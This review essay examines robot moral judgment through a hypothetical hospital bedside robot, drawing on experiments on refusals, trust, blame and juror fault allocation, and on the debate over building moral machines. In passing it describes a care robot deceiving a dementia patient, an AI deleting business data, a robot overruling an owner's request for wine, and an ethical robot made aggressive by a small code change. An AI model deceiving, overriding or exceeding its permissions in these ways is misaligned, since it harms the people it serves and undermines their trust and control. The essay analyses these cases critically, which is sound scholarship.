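The solution that Jackson and Williams propose is to move the moral check forward. When a request has several possible meanings, the robot now makes a temporary copy of its model of the world and simulates carrying out each one. It discards any meaning that would involve a forbidden action or state, or that it could not carry out. What it says depends on how many are left:

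- **None:** it explains why it cannot do any of them.
- **One:** it says that it assumes the speaker meant this one, and starts doing it.
- **Two or more:** it asks which one the speaker meant, mentioning only those it would be willing to do.

In a test of this, 80 people each watched one of two videos. In both, a man or woman alone in an office with the robot Pepper asks it to steal "the cash box". In one video, Pepper asks whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it says that it cannot steal either box because stealing is forbidden.

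The table compares the three experiments. A Bayes factor of 100 means that the results are 100 times more likely if the two groups really differ than if they don't.

| Experiment | People | What differed between the groups | Bayes factor for participants' own view | Bayes factor for the view they attributed to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, written exchange | 60 | The request and the matching question | 106.8 | 9,397.6 |
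| 2019, video | 58 | The request and the matching question | 309.6 | 331.1 |
| 2020, video | 80 | Only the robot's reply | 18.7 | 12,924.4 |

In the 2020 experiment, both groups heard the same request, so the robot's reply is the likely cause of the difference. But participants gave no ratings before the video, so the robot's refusal may have strengthened their objection to stealing, or its question may have weakened it. The evidence that the reply changed what people thought of the robot is also much stronger than the evidence that it changed their view of stealing.

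Together, the experiments make it likely that a robot's reply affects how permissible people say an action is, at least on a questionnaire a few minutes later. They don't show that anyone behaves differently afterwards or that the effect lasts. Jackson and Williams also note that they did not compare the robot with a human asking the same question, so a person's influence might be stronger or weaker.

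If norms weakened on a ward, visitors might ask the robot more often to silence alarms, or a junior nurse might begin silencing them without checking the patient. To detect this, the hospital could count the requests the robot refuses and ask staff about the same few shortcuts before the robot arrives and again some months later.

Very little moral judgment would be needed to largely fix this fault. The robot in the 2020 video checked a list of forbidden actions that included "steal" before it spoke, but it did not understand why theft is wrong.

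A list is less help when the permitted action is not the one the person wants. Suppose the hospital lets the robot give paracetamol without asking, but not morphine. The cancer patient, in agony, begs for "the painkiller", meaning morphine. Because only paracetamol is permitted, the robot says it assumes the patient means that and goes to fetch some. It has followed its rules but misunderstood the patient. Jackson and Williams accept that the robot should ask for confirmation where a wrong assumption could be harmful, as it could be here.

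A robot's refusal also has to fit the seriousness of the request. In another experiment that Jackson and Williams describe, a robot refused a more or less objectionable request, either politely or bluntly. People liked the robot less when it was blunt about the milder request, and thought it was not harsh enough when it was polite about the worse one. A robot that treats every forbidden action as equally forbidden cannot adjust its refusals in this way.

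Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, analyse refusals like these in terms of "face", the public self-image that people want to protect. Face has a positive side, the wish for approval, and a negative side, the wish to be free from imposition. They quote a formula from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson for how seriously a remark threatens the listener's face:

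*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*

*D* is the social distance between speaker and listener, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how much the remark imposes on the listener or conflicts with their self-image. Nobody can measure these precisely, but they help explain why some refusals offend. The visitor who wanted the alarm off probably thought he was helping the patient sleep. If the robot replies that endangering patients is forbidden, *R* is high because the reply implies that he is endangering one. The robot could instead say that the alarm has to stay on and offer to call a nurse about the noise.

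### Trust the robot hasn't earned

A robot can be good at protecting people's feelings without being able to judge anything. In Jackson and Williams's theory, a social agent must meet Floridi and Sanders's three conditions for agency and be able to affect other people's face, or public self-image, but it doesn't have to know whether an action is wrong. Their main example is SnackBot, which delivered snacks for several months, complimenting people's choices and apologising for delays. A hidden operator chose its lines from prepared scripts. To the people who ordered snacks it was a social agent, but its developers knew it was not an agent on its own.

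People may take a robot's social skill as a sign of moral skill. Williams (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, points out that a robot's body makes people more inclined to trust and obey it, and that language makes it seem more human and intelligent, so people are more likely to listen to it even if it knows nothing about the subject. Jackson and Williams add that many people already form one-sided bonds with robots, which leaves them open to emotional harm and manipulation. They think seeing a robot as a moral agent could make this worse if the robot lacks moral competence.

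*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) suggests that people are warier than this. The experiment changed the mine dilemma so that the repairman asks a human or robot assistant whether to switch the train, and the assistant recommends either switching it or leaving it alone. The researchers recruited 555 people, probably the same ones as in the study by Hanson, Starr and colleagues on blame for advisers. They excluded the 38.9% of the robot group who objected that a robot cannot be blamed, along with people who thought that giving advice wasn't blameworthy or who split the blame between adviser and repairman. This left 71 to 77 people for each version of the story.

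Participants blamed the robot more than the human, especially when it advised leaving the train alone (5.3 against 3.4 on a scale from 0 to 10). They also rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 7. The human scored higher than the robot on moral trust, which covers being ethical and sincere (4.5 against 3.7). Trust in the adviser's abilities did not differ overall, though the robot scored higher when it recommended switching (5.2 against 4.7). So even people who were willing to blame a robot did not assume that a capable robot was also ethical.

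This is some evidence against the idea that people automatically trust a capable robot on moral questions. But a patient who has talked to the same robot every night for three weeks may trust it more than participants who only read about one. The argument about norms also implies that the advice would change participants' own view of what the repairman should do, but the experiment didn't test this.

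Participants trusted both advisers more when they recommended switching the train. But in the earlier studies of the mine dilemma, people blamed a human more for switching it than for leaving it alone. A robot that gives the advice people trust most may therefore steer the repairman towards the choice they would blame him more for. A designer has to decide whether a robot should recommend what people expect of a robot or what they expect of the person it is advising.

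On the ward, people who trusted the robot without good reason would go along with what it said. A patient might take a second tablet because the robot said it was fine, or a nurse might stop checking its counts. The hospital could test for this by having the robot make an obviously doubtful recommendation about a harmless stand-in drug and seeing who questions it.

Better judgment would reduce the harm by making the robot deserve more of the trust it gets, but only in the areas where it can judge. A robot that makes good decisions about painkillers may sound just as confident when a patient asks whether to tell his children that he is dying. Giving it the vocabulary to explain its decisions about painkillers could make people more likely to trust its answer about the children. It would need the separate ability to recognise where its competence ends and say so.

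### Blame that reaches the wrong target

In all these cases, the robot influences what people do. It can also cause trouble when they blame it afterwards. Writers on responsibility for machines have two well-known worries about the humans involved.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in 2004. A machine that learns while in use may do something that neither its maker nor its owner could have predicted. If people are responsible only for what they could foresee or control, neither of them is responsible. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. One reply is that a hospital that uses a learning robot can foresee that it will sometimes do unforeseen things, and is responsible for using it anyway. This narrows the gap, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when a patient is harmed even though the hospital took every reasonable precaution.

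Madeleine Clare Elish described the *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the company behind it. A night nurse who had an override button but no time to press it is in this position.

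In a responsibility gap, no one deserves the blame, while in a moral crumple zone, somebody gets more of it than they deserve. Blaming the robot is a further problem because it can't pay compensation, lose its licence or recall a faulty product. If a victim's family think the robot is to blame, they may stop looking for a person or company that can do these things.

### What jurors did with the AI's share

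Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied whom people blame for harm involving an AI system when they are no longer allowed to blame the AI. They recruited 199 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree to act as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories, none involving a robot, in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm: a fake kidnapping, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, or lost business data.

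The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers defined "fault" as a lack of reasonable care that led to a foreseeable harm which probably would not have happened otherwise. They then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

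Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors did this much more often for the leaked manuscript (40% of judgments) and the lost data (37%) than for the fake kidnapping (16%) and the weight-loss plan (10%). One juror gave an AI that had deleted business data 65% of the fault, and saw no reason to blame the company separately because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion." Another blamed the AI for deleting files, but pointed out that it could delete them only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

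Three jurors began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript, where the victim was an author and the user was an editor who had given the text to an AI. They ended up with different ones:

| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
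| Juror C, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved all of the AI's share to the company. Juror B scaled up the other shares in proportion, so part of the AI's share went to the author and editor. Juror C gave the author and editor more than Juror B did and left the company with less than it had at the start.

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share of the blame goes to the victim or the user. How common it is depends on how much of that share the company should have absorbed. If the company should take all of it, as an employer answers for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault (73%). It went to the victim alone in 23, to the user alone in 31, and to both in 17. If it is acceptable to scale up the other parties' shares in proportion, as Juror B did, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is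 safer to rely on because the higher one counts proportional scaling, which is quite neutral, as leakage. Even the lower figure may include some ordinary changes of mind, since no comparison group divided the fault again with the AI still available.

The company gains from leakage, and the victim and the user lose. Suppose the author lost $100,000, and the law reduces her compensation by her own share of the fault and requires each other party to pay only for its own share. Under Juror A's division, she can claim $90,000, of which the company pays $55,000. Under Juror C's, she can claim $75,000, of which the company pays $30,000. If the editor has no money, the author receives only the company's payment. Some American states also deny any compensation to a victim who bears half the fault, so a few leaked percentage points could leave her with nothing.

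Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were at most slightly more likely to blame the AI in the stories. The correlation was 0.12 for capacities such as planning and self-control and 0.11 for feelings, and the true value of either could easily be zero. People may therefore blame a machine just because it did the damage. If this also holds for robots, making the bedside robot look less like a person would not reliably stop families from blaming it.

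The results may not carry over to a hospital. If they do, the patient is the victim and the nurse who set up the robot for the night is probably the user. A lawyer might ask why the patient did not press the call button and why the nurse did not look in. The warning signs would appear earlier. Families would complain that the robot was cruel or careless, incident reports would give "robot error" as the cause, and the hospital would replace the machine without asking the manufacturer how it was meant to behave when the connection failed. The hospital could count how many complaints name the robot, a member of staff or the manufacturer, and compare the counts with the findings of its own investigations.

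Giving the robot moral judgment would prevent some of these harms, but it would do little to fix how blame is assigned for the rest, because even a robot with excellent judgment is not a legal person and has no money. It might even shift blame from the people who built the robot to the robot itself, since a robot that weighs reasons and explains its decisions will probably seem more independent. People blamed Jarvis, the farming robot, more when it had the concepts to understand pollution, and some of Nguyen's jurors blamed the AI because they thought it had some independence from its makers.

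A robot that reasons about what is forbidden can help in one way, by keeping a record. If it stores which rule stopped it from giving morphine, who wrote that rule, and when it tried to reach the doctor, an investigator can trace the decision back to the hospital or the manufacturer. But a drug cabinet that logs every refused request could do much of this too. The family would also need to know that the record exists and whom to ask for it, which a notice beside the bed could tell them.

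## Whether to build in moral judgment, rely on safety features, or discourage the attribution

The hospital may wonder why it should want a robot with moral judgment if a bedside notice and a drug cabinet with a log can do so much. Writers on the subject mostly defend one of three designs, which are to build in moral judgment, to rely on safety features, or to discourage people from seeing the robot as a moral agent.

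Some scholars would build moral judgment into robots. Scheutz thinks morally competent robots are the only way to minimize harm to people. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote the book *Moral Machines*, call artificial moral agents necessary and, "in a weak sense, inevitable". Formosa and Ryan think only some robots need moral judgment.

Others would rely on safety features. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject every reason they found for building moral machines and ask for a moratorium on selling robots that are said to reason ethically. The robot ethicist Amanda Sharkey also wants safe machines rather than "ethical" ones. According to *Artificial Moral Agents* (Reiter, Norman and colleagues), she argues that machines do not care about human lives and can only decide as if they did, so the people who build and train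 them remain responsible.

The third design discourages people from seeing the robot as a moral agent, through its looks, its wording and what its owner discloses. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson is the best-known supporter of this approach. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins summarise her view, people own robots and are responsible for them, so designers should avoid making robots moral agents. Formosa and Ryan cite her worry that people will blame robots when they should blame developers or owners.

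A hospital can combine these designs. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Adam Poulsen describes a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer, because independence matters to him, but takes back the controls when he is about to hit something. The safety rule always takes priority, and the chair makes ethical decisions only within the limits of that rule. Such a chair could also be built without a face or voice, to discourage people from treating it as a moral agent.

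The proposed moratorium covers only robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills, so a manufacturer could comply by dropping the claim and selling the same robot. That might reduce misplaced trust, but it would not change how the robot behaves.

### The reasons for moral machines

Reiter and colleagues reviewed ten recent papers on whether to build machines with moral judgment. One was clearly in favour, two were against, and seven took no side. Formosa and Ryan wrote the paper in favour, answering van Wynsberghe and Robbins point by point. In Poulsen and colleagues, eight authors also answer van Wynsberghe and Robbins, but they write separately and often disagree with each other.

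Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, use Aristotle's ethics to assess the dispute and side mostly with the critics. They argue that a machine can choose means but not its own goals, and that moral agency covers the whole of life, not one domain. A robot that makes judgments only about painkillers would therefore not be a moral agent. The hospital needs to know whether the robot makes good decisions about painkillers, which it might do without being a moral agent.

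#### Inevitability

Wallach and Allen expect robots to need moral judgment because they are entering hospitals, homes and armies, where lives depend on what they do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can work in such a place without having a moral role there. A therapy dog, for example, is trained for its work but doesn't make moral judgments. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, estimates from a caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do. Kettles can also cause harm, so the possibility of harm is not enough to show that a machine needs moral judgment.

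Formosa and Ryan agree that a kettle does not need moral judgment, and they point out that something inevitable is not necessarily good. They claim only that some machines will have to make moral judgments because no human can step in quickly enough, as when a self-driving car is about to crash. Sison and Redín answer that people still choose whether to put such a car on the road.

This argument fails, but a weaker one holds. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa argues that if we fully automate a task that takes moral judgment when a person does it, we must either find a way for the machine to handle the moral side or ignore that side. Corti is not a counterexample, because it has not replaced the operator. The hospital could likewise have the robot measure pain and alert a nurse, but it would still need the nurse.

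#### Preventing harm

Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe with guards and sensors, or restrict where people use them. Lift doors have sensors, for example, and daycare centres don't allow chainsaws. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that if moral machines only prevent harm, their makers should call them "safe" instead of "moral". They quote the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls "moral" a linguistic "Trojan horse" because it smuggles in human ideas that don't correspond to anything in the machine.

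Formosa and Ryan reply that a robot can be as safe as possible and still have to choose whose safety comes first. Fossa gives a more telling example in Poulsen and colleagues. A patient of sound mind decides to stop eating, and her robot keeps feeding her. It does so safely, but many people would think it wrong. Susan and Michael Anderson, who build ethical robots, describe the reverse case, in which a robot rightly pushes a child over to keep him from running in front of a car.

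These examples show that safety is not all that matters, but a robot doesn't necessarily have to work out the rest for itself. The hospital could have the robot stop and call a nurse when a patient refuses to be fed.

#### Complexity

Engineers can't predict everything a complex robot will do, so some researchers want to give it ethical rules for unforeseen situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict its surroundings instead. AlphaGo's designers, for example, could not predict its next move, but it could only make moves in a game of Go.

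Robbins later called this approach "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, washes dishes inside a closed box, so it doesn't injure people nearby. For self-driving cars, the box would be a zone with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zone would still be exposed to human drivers, whom they consider more dangerous, and that people and animals could still get in.

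A hospital room is easier to control than a road. The robot can stay beside one bed, and its pump can have a maximum dose that the software cannot override. Its conversations are much harder to control because a patient may ask it anything, so the argument from complexity applies more strongly to the robot's speech than to its actions.

#### Public trust

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish trusting a friend, who can betray us, from relying on a machine, which can only disappoint us. They also find it inconsistent to want moral machines because robots are unpredictable and then expect the public to trust those machines.

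Formosa and Ryan think people can trust robots in both senses, but concede that moral judgment might make a robot less trustworthy. For instance, a care robot with moral judgment might deceive a woman with dementia to get her to take her medicine. They conclude that trust counts neither for nor against moral machines in general.

In a paper by Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield doubts that ethical behaviour would win people's trust, and notes that only field trials could settle the question. He thinks an elderly woman should be able to ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, and get a plain answer. A robot with fixed rules could give her that answer.

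#### Preventing misuse

In the film *Robot & Frank*, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him steal again. A robot with moral judgment might refuse, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins worry that such a robot would also limit people's freedom when it is unclear what counts as misuse. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and has to escape a violent partner, but her car's built-in breathalyser stops it from starting.

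Formosa and Ryan point out that this car has no moral judgment, and that one able to consider her situation might do better. But such a car would have to tell her apart from any drunk driver who says he is in danger. Poulsen, who favours moral machines elsewhere, would not give a breathalyser moral judgment, because it could do serious harm either way. An override that starts the car and alerts the police would help her without the machine having to reason morally.

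Giving a robot moral judgment can also create a new way to misuse it. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than a line of code. Overall, preventing misuse is a poor reason to build moral machines.

#### Better judgment than humans

Robots don't get tired and need not favour relatives, so some researchers expect them to judge better than people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that "better" presupposes a standard of moral truth, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one. A hospital doesn't need such a standard to recognise that one nurse handles patients' pain better than another. It can look at cases on which experienced people agree. The Andersons, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, would not let a machine act alone in any area where there is no such agreement.

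Formosa and Ryan give the example of a driver who must either hit a child or swerve into a tree and die. The driver can only react instinctively, while a car would have time to weigh moral considerations. But engineers and lawmakers have even more time, and can decide what the car should do before it leaves the factory. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, thinks that cars should follow the law in such dilemmas without any moral reasoning of their own.

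Van Wynsberghe and Robbins list six reasons for building moral machines, but they also reply to a seventh, that building them would help us understand morality. The Andersons, for example, claim to have found a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. This is a reason to build such machines in a laboratory, which the moratorium would allow.

### When a robot needs its own judgment

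None of these reasons supports moral judgment in robots generally, which leaves the question of which robots need it. Formosa and Ryan propose a test. A robot may need moral judgment if at least one of these conditions holds:

1. Harm will happen if the robot does nothing.
2. The robot has to weigh one person's safety against another's.
3. Safety conflicts with another important value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine.

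In addition, leaving the decision to a human must be impossible or too slow. Formosa and Ryan also include cases where asking a human would be too inefficient, or unnecessary or inappropriate for some other reason. A hospital could claim that asking a human is too inefficient on almost any night shift, so it should use the stricter condition that no human can decide in time.

Sison and Redín reply that a separate rescue robot could deal with cases where inaction allows harm, and that the other two conditions arise only if people let them, because the law can require that a human decide. They also ask what we gain by giving decisions to machines that cannot take responsibility. That inability is a good reason to keep a doctor on call, but a doctor who is legally required to decide may still not answer the phone.

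The test is also too easy to pass. A sprinkler passes it, because people may die in a fire before anyone can decide to turn the sprinkler on. Yet a sprinkler needs only a heat sensor, because everyone agrees about what it should do. A robot needs its own moral judgment only if it passes the test and its designers cannot decide the right action in advance.

| Machine | Does one of the conditions hold? | Can a human decide in time? | Does it need moral judgment? |
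|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster | No. It can burn someone, but it has no conflict to resolve | There is nothing to decide | No |
| Medication reminder, when a patient refuses a tablet | Yes. Missing the dose may do harm, but the patient is free to refuse | Usually, if a nurse can call back before the delay matters | Only for urgent medicines, if no rule covers the case |
| Home robot, when its owner asks for a fourth glass of wine | Yes. Her health conflicts with her freedom | Yes, usually the owner herself | Usually not |

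Formosa and Ryan are more willing to let a robot make moral judgments about medication. They point to EthEl, a robot built by the Andersons that weighs the harm of a missed dose against the patient's autonomy.

The morphine robot meets the strict test when the connection fails, because waiting allows harm, relieving pain conflicts with keeping the patient safe, and the robot can't reach anyone. But the hospital could make such failures much rarer by installing a second telephone line.

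### The fourth glass of wine

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the wine case to show that it can be hard to say what a good robot would do. An elderly person at home asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot brings the glass, it may contribute to poor health, but it also does what its owner asked.

Defenders of moral machines disagree about whether the robot should bring the wine. Formosa and Ryan say a relative usually would, depending on how drunk the person was, because we don't normally force healthy choices on others. Poulsen, in a paper with colleagues, puts wellbeing ahead of pleasure. The Andersons would have the robot refuse and call the doctor if the doctor had asked to be told about heavy drinking. Erica Neely thinks it depends on what the robot is for. A care robot should probably refuse if its owner agreed to have it look after her health, but a robot meant only for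 physical help should bring the glass. For someone receiving palliative care, the wine might do more good than harm.

Invented numbers can illustrate what the choice depends on. Suppose that serving a dangerous glass, such as one poured after the owner has taken a sedative, does 100 units of harm. Overruling her by refusing a glass does 10 units, whether or not it was dangerous. Asking a human does 2 units, since she has to wait and someone else learns how much she drinks, but that person always makes the right decision. A robot with good judgment refuses 80% of the dangerous glasses and 10% of the harmless ones. A robot with poor judgment refuses 50% of the dangerous glasses and 30% of the harmless ones.

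| What the robot does | Expected harm if 1 request in 20 is dangerous | Expected harm if 1 request in 4 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Always refuses | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Uses good judgment | 2.35 | 7.75 |
| Uses poor judgment | 5.6 | 16.0 |
| Asks a human | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The sum for good judgment at the lower risk is 0.05 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10) + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.35. With these numbers, good judgment does about as well as asking someone if the risk is low, but worse if it is high. Poor judgment does worse than plain obedience at the lower risk, and worse than always refusing at the higher one. A designer who can't show that a robot judges well may therefore do better with a fixed rule.

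The results also depend heavily on the harm assigned to being overruled. If it were 1 unit instead of 10, always refusing would be best at the lower risk. Whoever chooses this number is judging how much an old woman's freedom matters, and making the robot more accurate cannot settle that question.

The human the robot asks could be its owner rather than her doctor, since on an ordinary evening she is competent to decide. She and her doctor could agree, while she is sober, on a limit and on what the robot should do when she reaches it. The robot would then need to count glasses and perhaps notice whether she could still stand, but it would not have to decide how she should live.

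### Losing moral skills

If robots made more moral decisions, people might get worse at making them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take this worry about "moral deskilling" from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. Following Aristotle, they add that making moral decisions may be part of living well, so handing them over would be a loss even if the machine decided better.

Formosa and Ryan reply that the danger arises only if moral machines become widespread, and that it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just to stay in practice. People could still exercise their moral skills in relationships, literature, video games and virtual environments. Sison and Redín doubt that these are all equally good practice. In a paper with colleagues, Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates's complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says that complaint has never proved true.

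Poulsen's argument moves a little too quickly here. Socrates may have been right that writing weakens some kinds of memory, since few people now know long poems by heart, but most of us can live with that loss. A hospital ward may be less able to live with a nurse who has lost the habit of judging when a patient's pain is bad enough to wake a doctor, and she is unlikely to learn that from novels.

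Safety-only design can also erode nurses' judgment, because a cabinet that makes every decision by rule leaves them with nothing to practise. The risk depends on how much people still decide for themselves. To check for this loss of skill, the hospital could have its nurses judge a few recorded cases before the robot arrives and again every six months.

In *Taking Turing by surprise?*, Delacroix (2018) doubts that autonomous moral agents are desirable and instead recommends decision aids that regularly jolt their users out of moral complacency. People change their moral views partly because surprises disrupt their habits. Machines have no such habits, so she expects their moral outlook to drift away from ours until we can no longer understand it.

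That prediction is speculative, and it hardly applies to a robot with a narrow task and rules that its designers control. Her recommendation is easier to act on. The bedside robot could first ask the nurse whether she would give another dose, then show its own assessment and point out any disagreement. This would take a little longer, so it would not suit an emergency.

### Pretending to care

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also think that calling a machine "moral" invites users to believe that it cares about them. They argue that this may help sell robots but draws people into a one-sided and deceptive relationship. Nyholm et al. (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, describe a later argument by van Wynsberghe that a robot that seems to return favours is also deceptive, because its reciprocity is only an imitation meant to make people accept it.

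Formosa and Ryan compare robots that imitate feelings to actors, who deceive nobody by pretending to be sad. They think there is no moral problem if users know at some level that the robot is pretending, although young children may not know this. Rosas, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, allows care robots to imitate feelings as long as they really follow the caring principles that the imitation suggests. The Andersons think it is wrong to try to convince vulnerable people, including the very young, the elderly, and people with physical or mental disabilities, that a robot has feelings for them.

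The comparison with actors works for a healthy adult who bought a talking robot for fun, but less well for a frightened patient who did not choose the performance and can't leave. Rosas's condition also covers only some of what the robot might say. If the robot promises to keep trying to reach the doctor and does so, the patient loses nothing by believing it, but if it says it hates to see her in pain, she may put up with more pain to spare the feelings she thinks it has.

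A designer can check each line of the robot's speech by asking what the patient might do differently if she believed it, and whether she would regret that once she knew how the robot worked. "I'm sorry" would usually pass, since most people treat it as politeness, but "I'm worried about you" might not if the patient has few other visitors.

### When moral language attracts more blame

Building in judgment also conflicts with discouraging attribution when it comes to the robot's wording. A robot that explains its decisions in words such as "harm" and "wrong" may seem more like a moral agent, and so attract more misplaced trust and blame. If designers respond by giving it still more moral ability and vocabulary, they make the problem worse.

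The evidence for this is indirect. The experiments with Jarvis, the farming robot, and with robots described in mental terms suggest that a robot's apparent mind affects how people judge it. But they did not follow people over time, so they don't show whether attribution would keep growing or soon level off. It might even decline as users discovered what the robot could not do.

Removing the moral language altogether also has drawbacks. A robot with no words for wrongdoing can't object when someone asks it to steal, and its silence or questions may weaken people's norms. It would also be dishonest for a robot to weigh pain against risk and then say only "hospital policy", because that would hide the fact that a machine had made a judgment.

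A better approach is to let the robot judge but have it explain its decisions without claiming feelings or authority. It could say, "The pain score is 8. The limit that Dr Osei set for tonight allows one more dose, so I am preparing it." This tells the patient what is happening and who is responsible for the limit, without suggesting that the robot has a conscience.

The hospital could test whether this works by comparing four versions of the robot. Two would weigh reasons and two would follow a fixed rule, and in each pair one would use moral language and the other plain descriptions. If families blamed the robot more whenever it used moral language, even when it was only following a rule, the wording would be the cause, and the designer could change the script while keeping the robot's judgment.

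### What users want and what the rules require

A survey from Sweden suggests that many people might like such a robot. In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* (Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke, 2025), 271 people each imagined one of six robots and rated, from 0 to 100, how much they wanted it to have each of 12 mental abilities. Ratings for abilities to do with thinking and acting, such as planning, reasoning and explaining decisions, averaged about 69 to 76 for every robot except the cleaning robot, which averaged 58.5. Ratings for abilities to feel averaged about 25 to 29 for every robot except the companion robot, which averaged 41.6.

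The thinking and acting group included praising moral actions and disapproving of immoral ones, but the averages combine these with abilities such as planning, so people may have wanted a robot that reasons logically rather than one that tells them off. In the 84 comments that Nääs and colleagues analysed, 46 people said they wanted a robot without feelings, and 16 raised concerns about morality, several of whom asked whose morality the robot would follow. One person wrote that anyone who cannot be held accountable should not make moral decisions, while another thought an educational robot needed some sense of right and wrong to stop people from using it to hurt others.

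More than three-quarters of the survey participants were between 18 and 25, and many came from a university campus. The healthcare robot in the survey was a surgical robot, which would mostly be used while patients were asleep. A hospital should therefore ask its own patients the same questions, and ask about moral judgment separately from planning.

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to whether people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect in July 2026. Before then, the *South China Morning Post* reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable humanlike custom agents.

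Telling people that they are talking to a machine matters more for a voice on the telephone than for a robot beside a bed. The students who blamed Robovie could see that it was a robot, and so can the patient's family. Labeling the robot "this is an AI system" is unlikely to stop the family from blaming it. They would gain more from knowing who set the robot's limits, whether the robot can change them, and who will handle a complaint.

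Reiter and colleagues say that the AI Act and American policy proposals often lack clear guidance on who is liable when a machine's moral decision does harm. Disclosure can make things worse for users if companies write it to protect themselves. Nyholm et al. imagine a company that presents its care robot as able to look after an elderly woman. The robot gives her bad advice about what to wear, and she falls ill. When her family complain, the company refers them to the small print, under which she used the robot at her own risk.

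## How moral judgment can be built into a social robot and tested

An engineer has to build the part of a care robot that gives advice, regardless of who is responsible when that advice is bad, and "moral judgment" is too vague a specification to build from. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) divides moral competence into five elements. The last column below lists what could justify saying that the bedside robot has each one.

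| Element | What it involves | What would justify ascribing it to the bedside robot |
|---|---|---|
| System of norms | Knowing what people may, must and must not do, and where each norm applies | It keeps its voice down at night, but calls out if a patient with a broken hip tries to stand |
| Moral vocabulary | Words for norms, for breaking them and for responding afterwards, such as "allowed", "careless" and "forgive" | It calls a wrong dose careless if the nurse didn't read the label, but not if the label was wrong |
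| Moral cognition and affect | Judging actions and people by the norms, and responding to what people feel | It judges a late nurse less harshly once it learns that she was treating a cardiac arrest |
| Moral decision making and action | Letting norms guide the choice between possible actions | It breaks off its rounds to get help for a patient who is choking |
| Moral communication | Expressing judgments, explaining its own conduct and responding to criticism | It can tell the family why it withheld a dose, and answer their objections |

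A script could produce any of these once, so the robot would have to do them in situations that nobody had prepared it for.

Malle and Scheutz use the word "affect" without requiring that the robot feel anything. They think few people would insist that a robot isn't acting morally if it reduces people's pain by carefully considering the situation and their emotional states. Similarly, they think engineers can study which behaviour people take as a sign of caring, such as helping someone or giving them priority, without having to invent a special internal state for it. Some of these signs are easy to fake. A robot can look attentive by turning its head whenever a patient groans, but leaving another task to come to the bedside is better evidence of caring.

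To explain its actions, a robot needs speech and a record of which actions went to plan, because people expect different explanations for deliberate acts and accidents. If it deliberately withheld morphine, it should give the reasons that justified this, but if it dropped the syringe by accident, it should give the cause and say what it could have done differently. Malle and Scheutz also expect people to see robots as low in status, which limits how freely a robot can criticise anyone. It might have to overlook a nurse's rudeness but speak up if she skips a safety check.

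The boundaries between the elements of moral competence are partly a matter of convenience. Malle and Scheutz counted norms and vocabulary as one component in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (2014), but they separate them in *Learning How to Behave* because a robot needs norms to judge, act and communicate, but needs moral vocabulary mainly to communicate, so a silent robot could still judge quite well. They describe the moral competence of robots at the time as "at best rudimentary".

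### When people would see a moral agent

Malle and Scheutz predict that people will treat a robot as a moral agent if they perceive it to have norms, a moral vocabulary and at least one of the other three elements. They mean that people will blame the robot and ascribe obligations and some rights to it. However, people could blame a robot without thinking that it has any rights, as a family might with the bedside robot.

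The prediction is plausible as a sufficient condition, but less likely to hold as a necessary one. The repair robot in the mine stories never uses a moral word, yet about two-thirds of participants accepted it as a target of blame. Time may also matter. Malle and Scheutz mention a study of toddlers who at first responded to a robot very differently than to other children, but treated it as a peer after a few months. Being a peer isn't the same as being a moral agent, but the study suggests that first impressions of a robot may not last.

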